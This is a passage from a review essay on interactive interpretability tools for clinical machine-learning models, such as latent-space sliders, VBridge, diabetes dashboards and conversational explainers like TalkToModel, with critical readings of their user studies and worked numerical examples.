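This filter removed far more people from the harder models. With ten dimensions, 88% of workers remained for the model trained with digit labels, but only 42% for the plain autoencoder. The published completion rates are 0.71 and 0.35. If the excluded workers had solved nothing, including them would lower the rates to about 0.62 and 0.15. The filter probably made the difference between the models look smaller than it was, and certainly made the task look easier. A hospital that tried this with clinicians should expect some to give up and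 should count those who do.

People may also have done better with some models because those models produce less varied images, so a user who moves sliders at random finds the target sooner. Ross and colleagues accept that this may contribute. But people did better with the model trained with digit labels than with the ordinary β-TCVAE, even though the label-trained model's lower reconstruction error suggests it could reproduce a wider range of digits.

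### Trying the task on five laboratory values

The curves come closest to health data, since each one is a series of 64 numbers. But participants saw them as lines and never had to read the numbers. The values also shared one scale and had a natural order in time, while a set of laboratory values has neither.

Suppose a generator with two sliders produces the five values below. The numbers are invented, and "spread" means the standard deviation across patients. The target is the patient with both sliders at 0.

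| | Target | Only slider 1 at 1 | Only slider 2 at 1 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 140 | 140 | 141 | 4 |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 100 | 100 | 108 | 40 |
| Platelets (10⁹/L) | 250 | 250 | 270 | 80 |

The user starts with both sliders at 1. Suppose the program measures the distance between curves as the share of values that differ by more than 0.5, and uses the same threshold of 0.25 as for the digits. It then allows one value in five to differ by more than 0.5.

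If she moves slider 2 back to 0, only potassium differs by more than 0.5. The distance is 0.2, so the program reports a match, although a potassium of 6.0 can be dangerous and 4.0 is normal. If she moves slider 1 back instead, sodium, glucose and platelets all differ by more than 0.5. The distance is 0.6, so the program reports no match, although a doctor would consider the two patients practically the same.

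The result also depends on the units. In µmol/L, the two creatinine values are 88 and 124, so creatinine differs as well. This raises the distance for the first setting to 0.4, and the match disappears.

One remedy is to divide each difference by the spread and count the values that differ by more than half a spread. This reverses the original result. With slider 2 at 0, potassium is off by four spreads and creatinine by one, so the distance is 0.4. With slider 1 at 0, no value is off by more than a quarter of a spread, so the distance is 0 and the program reports a match.

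The user can finish without moving slider 1 under the first distance, and without moving slider 2 under the second, so the choice of distance also determines which dimensions she has to understand. Dividing by the spread doesn't make the distance clinically sensible either, because a rise in potassium from 3.5 to 4.5 counts the same as one from 5.5 to 6.5, even though only the second is dangerous.

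The way the values are drawn causes a similar problem. If they share one axis from 0 to 300 on a bar chart 300 pixels high, slider 1 lengthens the potassium bar by two pixels, while slider 2 lengthens the platelet bar by 20. If each value has its own axis with the normal range marked, the change in potassium stands out and the change in platelets hardly shows. Joining the five values with a line would give the user a shape to match, but the shape would depend on the order of the columns, which is arbitrary.

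If the drawing and the distance do not correspond, the user may see an obvious difference where the program reports a match. Something similar happened even with the digits, where eight of the ten think-aloud participants said the agreement percentage did not fit their own sense of how similar the images were.

Ross and colleagues expected such difficulties. They note that medical records can be displayed in many ways, and that the display should make it easy to see whether two instances are getting closer. They write that records, audio and text may require new ideas as well as a new distance measure and threshold. They also suspect that people cannot understand a hundred dimensions at once, each with its own slider, unless only a few matter at a time.

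### Patients who cannot exist

A generator can also produce impossible patients. If the effects in the table are linear, moving slider 1 to −3 gives a creatinine of −0.2 mg/dL and a potassium of −2.0 mmol/L. A program can prevent this by checking each column against a permitted range.

Impossible combinations are harder to catch. Direct bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, so it can't exceed the total. Suppose one slider raises the direct value to 2.0 mg/dL and another lowers the total to 1.0. Each value is common among patients and passes the range check, but no patient can have both. A malformed digit looks wrong at once, but this row looks normal unless the reader knows how the two columns are related. A reader who doesn't know might wrongly conclude from the sliders that direct and total bilirubin vary independently.

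Ross and colleagues mostly limit each slider to the range its dimension takes in the held-out data, but users can still combine values that never occur together.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *InterGenEHR+*, give clinicians a different kind of control. The clinician specifies some of the raw features, such as a ventilator setting, and a generator fills in the rest of the patient. If *b* is 1 for each specified feature and 0 for the others, the finished record is

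*x̂* = *b*·*x* + (1 − *b*)·*x̂*ᵤ,

calculated separately for each feature, where *x̂*ᵤ holds the generated values. A longer version does the same for every feature at every hour. The program flags requests outside the permitted ranges, and the clinician has to confirm the request before it generates anything.

Yang and colleagues developed this tool with the records of 874 patients whose blood received oxygen from a machine outside the body. They tested the generated records against clinical constraints, and clinicians rated the results as plausible and consistent with the requests, which range checks alone could not have shown. The tool is useful for generating patient records to test a prediction model, but it doesn't explain what any learned dimension means, because the clinician controls columns that already have names.

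### Checking the sliders against real instances

Moving a slider, like steering, shows only a dimension's effects. The encoder sets a real instance's value on that dimension, and it may also respond to things that moving the slider does not change.

In *DRAVA*, Wang, L'Yi and Gehlenborg (2023) present a tool that uses a VAE designed to learn disentangled dimensions. They applied it to 855 regions of a chromosome, drawn as heat maps that show which parts of the folded DNA tend to touch. In the generated images, one dimension seemed to control whether a large square contained smaller squares. But when they sorted the real regions by this dimension, some single squares with a thick diagonal also scored high. The generated images gave little sign of this, so a user who relied on the slider alone could have been wrong about which real regions scored high.

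For each dimension, Drava shows the user generated images and a histogram, and she can sort the real items into groups, 21 by default. If an item is in the wrong place, she moves it. Drava can then apply the correction only to similar items, or train a small classifier that sorts all the items again. One participant felt "safer and in control" with the first option, but agreed that it would be slow for large collections.

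Wang and colleagues tested the corrections with a simulated user who always gave the right label. The corrections made the sorting more accurate, and it beat a classifier that started without the learned dimension, though by less as the number of labels grew. Five specialists, including two genomics researchers and a professor who works on tissue images, also tried the tool. They found it helpful but complained that some dimensions had no clear meaning. The developers demonstrated the analyses and the specialists did little exploring on their own, so this is weak evidence that users can find such errors unaided.

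Wang and colleagues say that Drava requires items that people can see and that look broadly alike. They suggest drawing other data first, as they did with the DNA. This works if the drawing makes the relevant differences visible, which was difficult with the five laboratory values.

### Later studies with sliders

Most later tests of slider interfaces have also used images. Dang and colleagues had 138 people match generated faces using between one and ten sliders. They left out the agreement percentage because some of Ross and colleagues' participants had watched the number and ignored what the sliders did. More sliders made the task harder. Small preview images along each slider helped people move the sliders more purposefully, but there was no evidence that the previews made people faster or more accurate. *LatentGandr* (2026) compares those preview sliders with a newer interface, again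 by asking people to reconstruct images.

*Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) reviews interactive reconstruction, but the only datasets it lists for the method are the original shapes, curves and digits. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on health records.

Electrocardiograms are the most promising clinical case, because cardiologists already read them as curves. *Quest for the ideal assessment of electrical ventricular dyssynchrony* describes FactorECG, a VAE that learned 21 dimensions from 1.1 million electrocardiograms. A doctor can vary each dimension interactively and see how the shape of a heartbeat changes. In 1,306 patients due to receive a pacemaker that coordinates the heart's contractions, these dimensions predicted death, a heart transplant or an implanted heart pump with a c-statistic (a measure much like the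 AUC) of 0.69. QRS area, a single measurement of the main spike in each heartbeat, reached 0.61.

Other groups have adopted the approach. Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues, in *A Novel Variational Autoencoder Framework for Explainable AI-ECG*, trained a similar model on over 3 million electrocardiograms. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography to predict regurgitant valvular heart diseases* explains its predictions of leaking heart valves with traversals of the three most important dimensions.

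FactorECG and the valve study simplify the problem by using a median heartbeat, which gives every patient a curve of the same kind. *The cost of explainability in artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiogram models* notes that VAEs have trouble with the usual ten-second recording, where the learned dimensions mix patterns that extend over several beats. A health record is more like the ten-second recording, since the same event can occur at any time. The traversals also need testing with cardiologists, because traversals did poorly at distinguishing good models from bad in Ross and colleagues' guessing task. A matching test with a median heartbeat as the target would be easy to set up.

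For an ordinary table of patient data, Ayvaz and Baytaş (2021), in *Investigating Conversion from Mild Cognitive Impairment to Alzheimer's Disease*, replaced the viewer with a classifier. They trained a VAE on a table of cognitive test scores, brain volumes and other measurements from people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia. They then found the direction *u* along which the patients' learned values varied most, moved a patient with mild impairment along it, and decoded the result:

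*z*\* = *z* + *αu*, *x̂* = decoder(*z*\*).

*α* works like a slider, although no user moved it in this study. Ayvaz and Baytaş explain that a person can see the effect of such a change in an image, but with patient data they needed a second model to classify whether the new patient had dementia. They compared the patients before and after the change to find which measurements had changed, and a neurologist confirmed that the results were clinically credible.

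The classifier can show that the diagnosis has changed, but not whether the new patient could exist. For example, one of the variables is APOE4, the number of copies a person has of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. This number is zero, one or two, and it stays the same for life. In the data it averaged 0.55 for patients with mild impairment and 0.88 for those with dementia, so a decoder that follows the averages could change a patient's number of copies or set it to a fraction such as 0.7.

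## Linking a model's features back to the patient's record

Moving a slider produces an artificial patient, but a doctor treating a real patient may prefer to know what in that patient's record made a feature high. A heat map can mark the pixels that affected an image classifier's output. *VBridge* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) offers something comparable for health records, showing clinicians the measurements behind features such as the mean pulse during an operation.

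These are raw features, but each one already summarises many measurements, which makes it unfamiliar. A doctor is used to reading the pulse as a curve and may not know how to interpret a high "trend", the slope of a line fitted to that curve.

### Six clinicians and seven requirements

The records came from a children's hospital in Zhejiang, China, and covered more than 14,000 intensive-care admissions between 2010 and 2019. Cheng and colleagues selected 1,826 children who had heart surgery on cardiopulmonary bypass, in which a pump takes over from the heart and lungs. A quarter of these children developed complications. Five models each predicted one type of complication: lung, cardiac, arrhythmia, infectious or other. The vital signs recorded during surgery alone came to about 413 readings per child.

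Six clinicians from the hospital helped design the tool. Two were chief physicians in cardiac intensive care and four were cardiology residents, with between 8.5 and 29 years of experience. All six gave an hour-long interview about an early mock-up, and three later tried a prototype. Everyone wanted to check the original records behind a feature, and one said, "Manually checking without any clues would take me 10-20 minutes". Cheng and colleagues drew up seven requirements in three groups:

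- Features: arrange them in a hierarchy, give each a reference value, and let the user sort them, filter them and try out changes.
- Data: give an overview of the patient's records, and show the detailed measurements with reference values.
- Bridge: connect each feature to its records, and highlight the stretches of time that influenced it most.

The tool's overview is a grid with a row for each type of record and a column for every few hours. A darker cell contains more entries, and a wider box inside it means more of them are abnormal. A clinician can select cells that look unusual and open the measurements as line charts.

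### Following one infant's mean lactate

In the first case study, a clinician with ten years of experience examined a two-month-old with a high predicted risk of cardiac complications. One feature he followed was the mean lactate level during surgery. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.

The hierarchy starts with two groups, features from before surgery and features from during surgery. Each has a bar for its contribution to the prediction, and the bar for "during surgery" was much longer. Inside that group, features from the same series of measurements form a smaller group, so the mean, standard deviation and trend of lactate appear together. Most of lactate's contribution came from the mean. A group's bar is the sum of its features' SHAP values, which keeps the list short but can hide contributions that cancel. If a group's only contributions are +0.3 from the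 trend and −0.3 from the standard deviation, its bar has no length, and a clinician who displays only the top five groups, as this one did, may never open it.

An arrow showed that the infant's mean lactate was above the reference range. The clinician had chosen to compare the infant with others between 28 days and 12 months old, 550 without complications and 319 with them. Cheng and colleagues describe the range as the 95% confidence interval of the mean in the group without complications. Such a range would be far too narrow, because a confidence interval for a mean shows how precisely we know the average and shrinks as the group grows. With 550 infants and a bell-shaped distribution, it would extend only 0.08 standard deviations to either side of the mean, and about 93% of the infants without complications would count as abnormal. In the second case study, a clinician found no abnormal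 stretches in three important measurements, so the program probably used a wider range than the paper describes.

The clinician could then test what would happen if the value were normal, by having the tool move one feature to the edge of its reference range and recompute the prediction. He concluded that the abnormal lactate mattered considerably. But when he did the same for the length of the operation and the time on bypass, which had the two largest contributions, the prediction hardly changed. This may be because the two tend to be long together, so correcting either one leaves the other as evidence of a difficult operation. For lactate, the test also changes only the mean and does not produce a series of readings that would have that mean.

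### Finding the stretch that matters

To find out when the lactate had risen, the clinician opened its line chart. The tool can make this connection because the program that generates the features, Deep Feature Synthesis, keeps track of the tables and measurements each one came from. The tool can also shade the most influential stretches of the chart, which it finds in four steps:

1. Replace a short window of consecutive measurements with a straight line.
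2. Recompute the feature. If it was *x* and is now *x*′, credit each measurement in the window with (*x* − *x*′)/|*x*|.
3. Move the window along and repeat, adding up the credits.
4. Shade the stretches with exceptionally high totals, keeping those that push the feature away from its reference value.

Suppose the lactate readings are 2, 2, 8, 2 and 1, with a mean of 3. If the window covers the middle three, drawing a straight line from the first of them to the last changes 2, 8 and 2 to 2, 2 and 2. The mean falls to 1.8, so each of the three readings gets a credit of (3 − 1.8)/3 = 0.4.

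Cheng and colleagues describe the line as "a linear curve fit to the points in the window", which usually means a least-squares line. The least-squares line through 2, 8 and 2 is flat at 4. Replacing the readings with three 4s leaves their sum unchanged, so the mean stays at 3 and the credit is 0. Every window would get a credit of 0 for the mean, and also for the trend if that is a least-squares slope, so the program presumably draws the line in some other way.

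None of the four steps runs the prediction model. Cheng and colleagues left it out because removing a few of a child's thousands of measurements barely changes the prediction. The shading therefore shows what made the feature high or low, and it would look the same for any other model that used the feature.

### What the clinicians concluded

The lactate chart showed lactate rising after 2 p.m. and leaving the reference range after 3 p.m. The clinician suspected the bypass was the cause and added the pulse chart, where a very low pulse between 3 and 5 p.m. showed him when the bypass had taken place. Lactate was already high at 3:11, too early for the bypass to have caused it. He then noticed a sudden drop in pulse at about 2:30, which he took as a sign of an emergency rescue, and decided that the rescue was the more likely cause. He could not have worked this out from the mean alone.

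The shading on the pulse chart mostly covered the bypass. He thought the model should also have used the earlier drop, but he still trusted the prediction. He could not tell from the shading whether the model had used the drop, because the shading does not depend on the model.

In the second case study, a chief physician with 20 years of experience began with the record of an 11-month-old. She thought complications unlikely because oxygen saturation, pulse and lactate all looked normal, but the model predicted a high risk of lung complications. One of the largest contributions to the prediction came from carboxyhaemoglobin, which forms when carbon monoxide binds to haemoglobin in the blood. She knew it as a test for carbon monoxide poisoning and had never used it to judge the risk of complications. On the charts, it peaked just after a period when the infant's exhaled carbon dioxide was abnormal.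 She also noticed a high value that she had overlooked in another blood test, a possible sign of anaemia. She came to agree with the prediction and wanted to study carboxyhaemoglobin further.

Cheng and colleagues do not report whether this infant developed lung complications, so the tool may have changed an experienced doctor's mind for the worse. They acknowledge that clinicians who see the prediction first may look only for evidence that supports it. They left evaluating the accuracy of clinicians' decisions to future work. Both clinicians in the case studies had also helped develop the tool. Two others from the original six clinicians tried it afterwards and praised it, but nobody compared it with a plain list of SHAP values.

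There is a good argument for the links even without such a comparison. During development, the team traced an apparent cardiac arrest to a faulty sensor. A bad reading can distort a mean without showing in the number, but a clinician looking at the curve might spot it.

### A dashboard for diabetes risk

Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues (2023), in *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset*, tested a dashboard with many more people. Their logistic regression used Slovenian primary-care records to predict the risk of diabetes from columns such as blood glucose, waist circumference and physical activity. The dashboard had five panels:

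- the patient's details, with the predicted risk
- a patient summary, which placed each value on a chart of its distribution among all patients and coloured it according to the recommended range
- risk factors, with percentages based on SHAP
- recommendations, meaning changes that would lower the predicted risk
- "risk recovery", a chart of the predicted risk over time.

Eleven people with backgrounds in nursing and patient care first tried a clickable mock-up in interviews. The patient summary was the favourite for most tasks, although some people could not read its distribution charts. One asked, "what does the peak mean?", and five of the 11 failed to say how the patient compared with others. Almost half had trouble with the risk recovery chart, including one who said, "I really don't know. It's something to do with months". Six people could not work out what would happen if the patient's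 blood sugar were lower, partly because the controls were hard to find.

After revising the design, Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 45 health professionals and 51 people with diabetes online. They measured understanding by grading each answer and the reason given for it:

| Task | Professionals: correct | Professionals: correct with a sufficient reason | Patients: correct | Patients: correct with a sufficient reason |
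|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a patient's current risk | 91% | 84% | 76% | 63% |
| Suggest ways to lower it | 100% | 69% | 88% | 45% |
| Explain why it is high or low | 96% | 91% | 88% | 67% |
| Compare the patient with others | 73% | 62% | 65% | 55% |

When participants rated the panels, 98% of the professionals and 94% of the patients found the patient summary somewhat or very easy to understand. Yet both groups gave the fewest correct answers on the comparison it was best suited to. Misreading was not the only cause, since nine professionals who got the comparison wrong had ignored the summary and looked up other patients one at a time.

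About two thirds of each group named the patient summary as the most useful panel for deciding what to do. But people used several panels together, and Bhattacharya and colleagues did not test any separately, so the graded answers don't show which kind of explanation people understood best. The summary also contains very little about the model. Apart from the controls for trying out changes, it shows the patient's values, other patients' values and the recommended ranges, which would be the same for any model. Someone could correctly explain a high risk by pointing to a blood glucose value shown in red, without knowing how much weight the model gives to glucose.

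The risk factor panel came from the model, but it listed only factors a patient can change. An older patient whose risk was due mainly to age would not have found age on the list.

### What makes a column usable

Both tools depend on the clinician being able to make sense of the columns. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, argue that even a simple model is only as interpretable as its columns. Some of them had worked on VBridge, and they also drew on projects in child welfare, online education, cybersecurity and satellite monitoring. Among the properties they list are these:

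| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The user knows what the words refer to | "Age", but not "x12" |
| Human-worded | The wording is natural to the user | "Gender: male", but not "gender is male: TRUE" |
| Understandable | It is a real quantity the user can reason about | Age, but not the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | The user can see why it would relate to the outcome | Horsepower, for predicting a car's top speed |
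| Trackable | The user can find the data it came from | A mean heart rate shown beside the heart rate curve |
| Simulatable | The user could recompute it from those data | Total miles per year, but not "test grade over time" |

A column can have some of these properties and lack others. The chief physician understood carboxyhemoglobin but at first saw no reason for it to predict complications. In the child welfare project, one expert could not imagine why missing birth dates for both parents would lower the predicted risk to a child. Zytek and colleagues found that such columns caused more confusion and distrust than the model or the type of explanation did. Researchers have seldom studied the problem directly. Of 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features, 30 offered some definition or measure of interpretability, and only one measured it with a user study.

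Making columns easier to understand moves the explanation away from what the model uses. Zytek and colleagues give the example of a developer who hides the effect of race inside a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors". They also warn that a model restricted to columns people find meaningful cannot reveal anything unexpected. That restriction would have kept carboxyhemoglobin off the chief physician's list.

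### Drawing how a model uses its columns

Readers may recognize a column's name without knowing what role the column plays in a particular model. *Beyond Importance Scores* (Ghorbani, Berenbaum and colleagues, 2021) draws each column as an arrow. An arrow's length shows how important the column is, and two arrows point the same way if the model can use one column in place of the other.

To compute the arrows, they train many decision trees and let each split choose from a random subset of the columns, so that weaker columns can also appear. They then count how often each pair of columns occurs within a few steps of each other on a path through a tree, and reduce the counts to two dimensions with singular value decomposition, a standard method for compressing tables. Suppose lorazepam occurs 40 times near insomnia and 20 times near age, while alprazolam occurs 20 and 10 times. If their other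 counts have the same ratio, their arrows point in the same direction and lorazepam's is twice as long.

This could help with a problem in Lage and Doshi-Velez's procedure. Its acceptance score misses two drugs for the same condition if doctors rarely prescribe both to one patient. Ghorbani and colleagues tested a similar case with artificial data in which the columns were statistically independent, but pairs of them played the same role in the rule that produced the outcome. The arrows matched up these pairs, which correlations between the columns could not have done.

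But columns that are interchangeable for a prediction do not necessarily belong to the same concept. In a model that predicted lung cancer from 341 columns of UK Biobank data, age-related columns pointed in the same direction as the time since a person had stopped smoking. A doctor would treat age and time since quitting as separate concepts, just as she would leave "other insomnia" out of the anxiety list. Ghorbani and colleagues ran no user study, and their method works only for random forests and similar models.

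### When the network defines the feature

In all of these tools, a person or a short formula defined the features. Cheng and colleagues say that VBridge would be less effective for features from representation learning, whose connections to the record can be very complex. For example, a network might combine the infant's lactate, pulse and hundreds of other inputs into a feature *h* with a value of 2.3.

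Many of these methods would still run on *h*. SHAP could score its contribution to the prediction, and the window method could find the measurements that raise it, although they might be scattered over dozens of charts. The doctor could see from a reference range of, say, 0.1 to 0.4 that 2.3 is unusual, but not what is unusual about the infant. She could lower *h* to 0.4 and watch the prediction change, without learning which treatment or measurement the change in *h* corresponds to. The feature *h* has no natural place in the hierarchy, because it may combine features from before and during surgery.

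She lacks a short description of which variables *h* responds to, in what direction and at what time. Someone would also have to check the description, for example by testing whether clinicians who have read it can predict the value of *h* for new patients.

Some recent systems avoid the problem by explaining a second model instead. Huang, Lu and Ma (2026), in *Visualizing and Interpreting Temporal Care Team Dynamics for Cancer Survival Risk Analysis*, predict survival with a neural network that tracks which staff read or wrote each patient's notes. Their display shows the predicted risk as a ring of bars, one per week. Clicking on a week shows which specialties were active and how much each contributed. The contributions come from a separate logistic regression on named columns, such as the involvement of nurses. Huang, Lu and Ma trained this regression on the patients' outcomes rather than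 the network's predictions, so it doesn't imitate the network, unlike Elshawi and Al-Mallah's simple model, which imitates their random forest. They warn that the regression's weights are not a direct breakdown of the network.

The same substitution affects their what-if control. If the network's risk is *p* and the user reduces a column *x* by *δ* per cent, the new risk is

*p̂* = σ(log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − *β* · (*δ*/100) · |*x*|),

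where *β* is the column's weight in the logistic regression. For one patient with colorectal cancer, a 20% cut in surgery-related activity raised the average risk from 86.5% to 96.9%. The network never processed the altered record, so its own prediction might have moved much less, or in the other direction.

Other researchers work on the network's own features. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) breaks down the internal values of a model of patient histories. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the description the doctor needs, because it gives each learned feature its own list of variables and time windows. The features still had no names, so a language model named each one from the measurements of the patients in whom it was strongest.

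## Asking a model questions in conversation, compared with reading a dashboard

To use VBridge or the diabetes dashboard, a clinician has to know which chart or panel to check. A conversational explainer lets her type a question instead. If she asks why the model rates a patient as high risk, the program runs SHAP or a similar method, and she doesn't need to know what the method is called or where to find it.

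### From a question to an operation

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, presented a system of this kind that works with any table of data and any classifier. It answers a question in three steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a short program made up of fixed operations.
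2. The system runs that program on the data and the prediction model.
3. It inserts the results into a sentence that the developers wrote in advance.

| Question | Operation |
|---|---|
| Which values mattered most for this patient? | Compute a contribution score for each column and sort the scores |
| What would have to change for the model to predict "no diabetes"? | Search for a counterfactual, an altered version of the patient for whom the prediction is the opposite |
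| What does the model predict for patients over 30? | Filter the table by age, then predict |
| What if their BMI were 10 points higher? | Reuse the last filter, add 10 to BMI, then predict again |
| Where does the model go wrong? | Look for patterns among the patients it misclassifies |

In one of Slack and colleagues' examples, the model predicts diabetes for 53.2% of people over 30, and for 69.9% after their BMI is increased by 10. The program changed only the BMI column, left glucose and everything else as they were, and ran the model again. The second figure is easy to misread because it describes how the model responds to altered rows, and people who really gained that much weight would probably change in other ways too. A slider on a dashboard has the same limitation, which is easier to forget in a conversation, where the question and answer are ordinary sentences about patients.

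The translation can also go wrong. Slack and colleagues trained the language model on tens of thousands of automatically generated pairs of questions and programs, and the system allows only programs that follow its grammar. This guarantees that the program runs, but not that it answers the user's question. On questions about diabetes that online workers had reworded, the best version produced exactly the right program 76.8% of the time. When a question needed a combination of operations absent from the training data, accuracy fell to 51.2%. The answers usually restate the filter, for example "age greater than 30", so an attentive user can catch some errors.

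Attribution methods often disagree about which columns matter, so TalkToModel chooses between them with a test of faithfulness. It adds random noise to the columns that a method ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves:

average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* + *ε*·*m*)|,

where *ε* is the noise and *m* is 1 for the chosen columns and 0 for the rest. The program does this for the top column, then the top two, and so on up to half of the columns, and adds up the results. Suppose there are eight columns. One method's ranking gives 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.20 and another's gives 0.01 + 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.15, so the system uses the first. This saves the user from a choice that few clinicians could make, though it may also hide a disagreement that would have made her more cautious.

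### TalkToModel's user test

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source dashboard. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without machine-learning experience, and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning. The model predicted diabetes from eight columns. Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions with one interface and five similar ones with the other, in random order, and could answer "could not determine".

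| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: answers that were correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: answers that were correct | 62.5% | 100% |

The healthcare workers answered 49% of questions correctly with the dashboard and 79% with TalkToModel, counting unanswered questions as wrong. The median time per question fell from 159 seconds to 76. Of the healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use the conversational interface in future, compared with 54% of the machine-learning group, even though that group had made no mistakes with it. One member of the machine-learning group preferred to look at the data and reach a conclusion without such help.

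The differences are large, but the test measured a narrow skill. A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for one person's prediction. Participants could type this into TalkToModel almost word for word, while on the dashboard they had to open the right tab, select the right person and sort the columns. Two questions about the most important columns for one person accounted for almost half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard. Conversation is evidently a faster and more reliable way to look up an explanation than the dashboard. The test did not measure whether participants understood the model any better afterwards or could have recognised a wrong prediction.

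### The Explainability Assistant against the same dashboard

Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, compared explainerdashboard with a newer conversational system, the Explainability Assistant. The assistant uses an off-the-shelf language model that needs no training for each new table. The language model receives descriptions of 20 functions and selects which to call and for which patient. It never receives the results, which the system displays in fixed templates next to the language model's one-sentence description of what it will do.

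This arrangement keeps the stored patient records away from the company that runs the language model, and it prevents the language model from misquoting a number. It also restricts the conversation, because a language model that has not seen a ranking can't tell which column the user means by "the second one on that list" or pick out the first one for her. One participant complained of getting ranked tables when asking for the single most important factor.

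Barbu and colleagues tested six language models on 343 requests. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which they later used with participants, chose the right functions and details 87% of the time. It was much less reliable on the 97 requests where it should not have called a function, for example because the user hadn't specified a patient or had asked for something the system couldn't do. It got about a third of these wrong. Two of the other models sometimes filled in patient 0 or 1 when the user hadn't named a patient, so a clinician could read the explanation for the wrong patient.

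The user study was very small. Barbu and colleagues recruited ten people and discarded five because their questionnaires showed signs of improper AI use or of participation just for the €25 gift card. The other five included a radiotherapist, a final-year medical student, and master's students in physiotherapy and public health. They worked online without supervision. The prediction model was a small decision tree that used 13 columns to predict heart disease and was right for 80% of 60 test patients. Both interfaces offered SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if changes for this same tree, and each came with six questions. One asked whether the most important factor made sense to the participant, and the other five went as follows:

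| Task | Assistant | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Find a patient's prediction | 5 of 5 correct | 5 of 5 correct |
| Find the effect of changing one column | 5 of 5 correct | 5 of 5 correct |
| Name the column that contributed most for one patient | 4 of 5 correct | 0 of 5 correct |
| Describe the model (assistant) or the dataset (dashboard) | 4 of 5 correct | 2 of 5 gave a substantive answer |
| Find a change that alters the prediction | 5 of 5 gave a substantive answer | 4 of 5 gave a substantive answer |

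The last three rows favour the assistant, but the comparison is flawed. The description task used a different question for each interface. To find the most important column, everyone looked up patient 39 with the assistant and patient 55 with the dashboard, so a difference between the patients could be mistaken for a difference between the interfaces. Slack and colleagues avoided this by randomising which set of questions went with which interface.

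On a five-point scale, median ratings for ease of use, clarity and understanding were two points higher for the assistant than for the dashboard. Median ratings for trust and willingness to use the tool again were the same for both. The participant with the most clinical experience rated the two interfaces identically on every measure. Barbu and colleagues report no task times, so their study doesn't show whether conversation is faster.

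Five participants are also too few for a useful significance test. If each were equally likely to prefer either interface, all five would agree with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.06. One participant had no preference, so at most four could agree, and the probability of all four agreeing by chance is 0.125. Barbu and colleagues therefore make no claims of statistical significance.

They put more weight on the interviews with three of the participants, all of whom recommended combining the two interfaces. One wanted a chatbot inside the dashboard, another wanted dashboard elements inside the chat, and the third thought a dashboard makes a professional look more expert. These recommendations are weak evidence that clinicians would use both interfaces, because people lose nothing by asking for both. A combined tool may still well be the best design.

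### What the participants misread

The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. When asked to describe the prediction model, one participant answered "gemini 3.1 flash lite", which was the language model that ran the conversation. The heart disease predictions came from the decision tree, which the participant never saw directly. Someone who confuses the two will judge the predictions by the chatbot's reputation instead of the tree's performance on test patients.

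Using the dashboard, all five participants answered "thal" for patient 55. Barbu and colleagues think they confused the explanation for that patient's prediction with the model's overall ranking of columns, which the dashboard also shows and in which "thal" came first. The two can differ greatly, because a column that matters little for most patients may determine the prediction for one.

Two participants may also have been looking at the right chart but wondering whether its baseline, which for SHAP scores is an average prediction, counted as a cause. One couldn't tell whether the answer was "thal" or "average of population", and the other reasoned that the average should probably be left out because it was the starting point.

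The column's name, "thal", is also a problem. Barbu and colleagues describe it as thalassemia status, which would be an inherited blood disorder. But the codes in the original dataset stand for "normal", "fixed defect" and "reversible defect", which are results of a thallium heart scan. An explainer that expands the abbreviation wrongly will fluently explain the wrong medical fact, and neither interface can protect the user from that error.

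A participant who worked in primary care in Estonia noted that doctors there record cholesterol in mmol/L, whereas the tools used mg/dl, so a familiar 5.2 appears as about 201. This is easy to convert. The participant also pointed out that Estonian general practitioners have no access to one of the model's inputs, the number of major vessels seen on fluoroscopy, a kind of X-ray imaging. Improving the explanation would not give them that measurement.

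Participants also wanted normal ranges beside the values, as did the cardiovascular professionals interviewed about explanations in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. The paper reports strong support for SHAP charts, although several people didn't understand the axis labels until someone explained them.

### Relying on the model too much

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) examined what people do with a prediction once they have an explanation. In the study, 306 participants decided whether to approve loan applications, each described by 11 columns. They first decided alone, then saw the model's advice and could change their decision. Some participants could explore explanations on a dashboard, and others could ask for them in conversation. The explanation methods included SHAP, counterfactuals and what-if changes.

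Ideally, people follow a model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Users of both interfaces relied on the model too much. Conversation improved understanding and trust only to a limited extent, and using a large language model to hold the conversation made over-reliance worse. He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have explored an explanation believe they understand the model better than they do.

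Neither TalkToModel's test nor Barbu and colleagues' study can rule out the same problem with patients, though doctors may be more willing to overrule a model in their own field than people were with loan applications. The decision tree for heart disease was wrong for one test patient in five, but participants never had to decide whether to accept a prediction, so a clinician could look up every contribution score correctly and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

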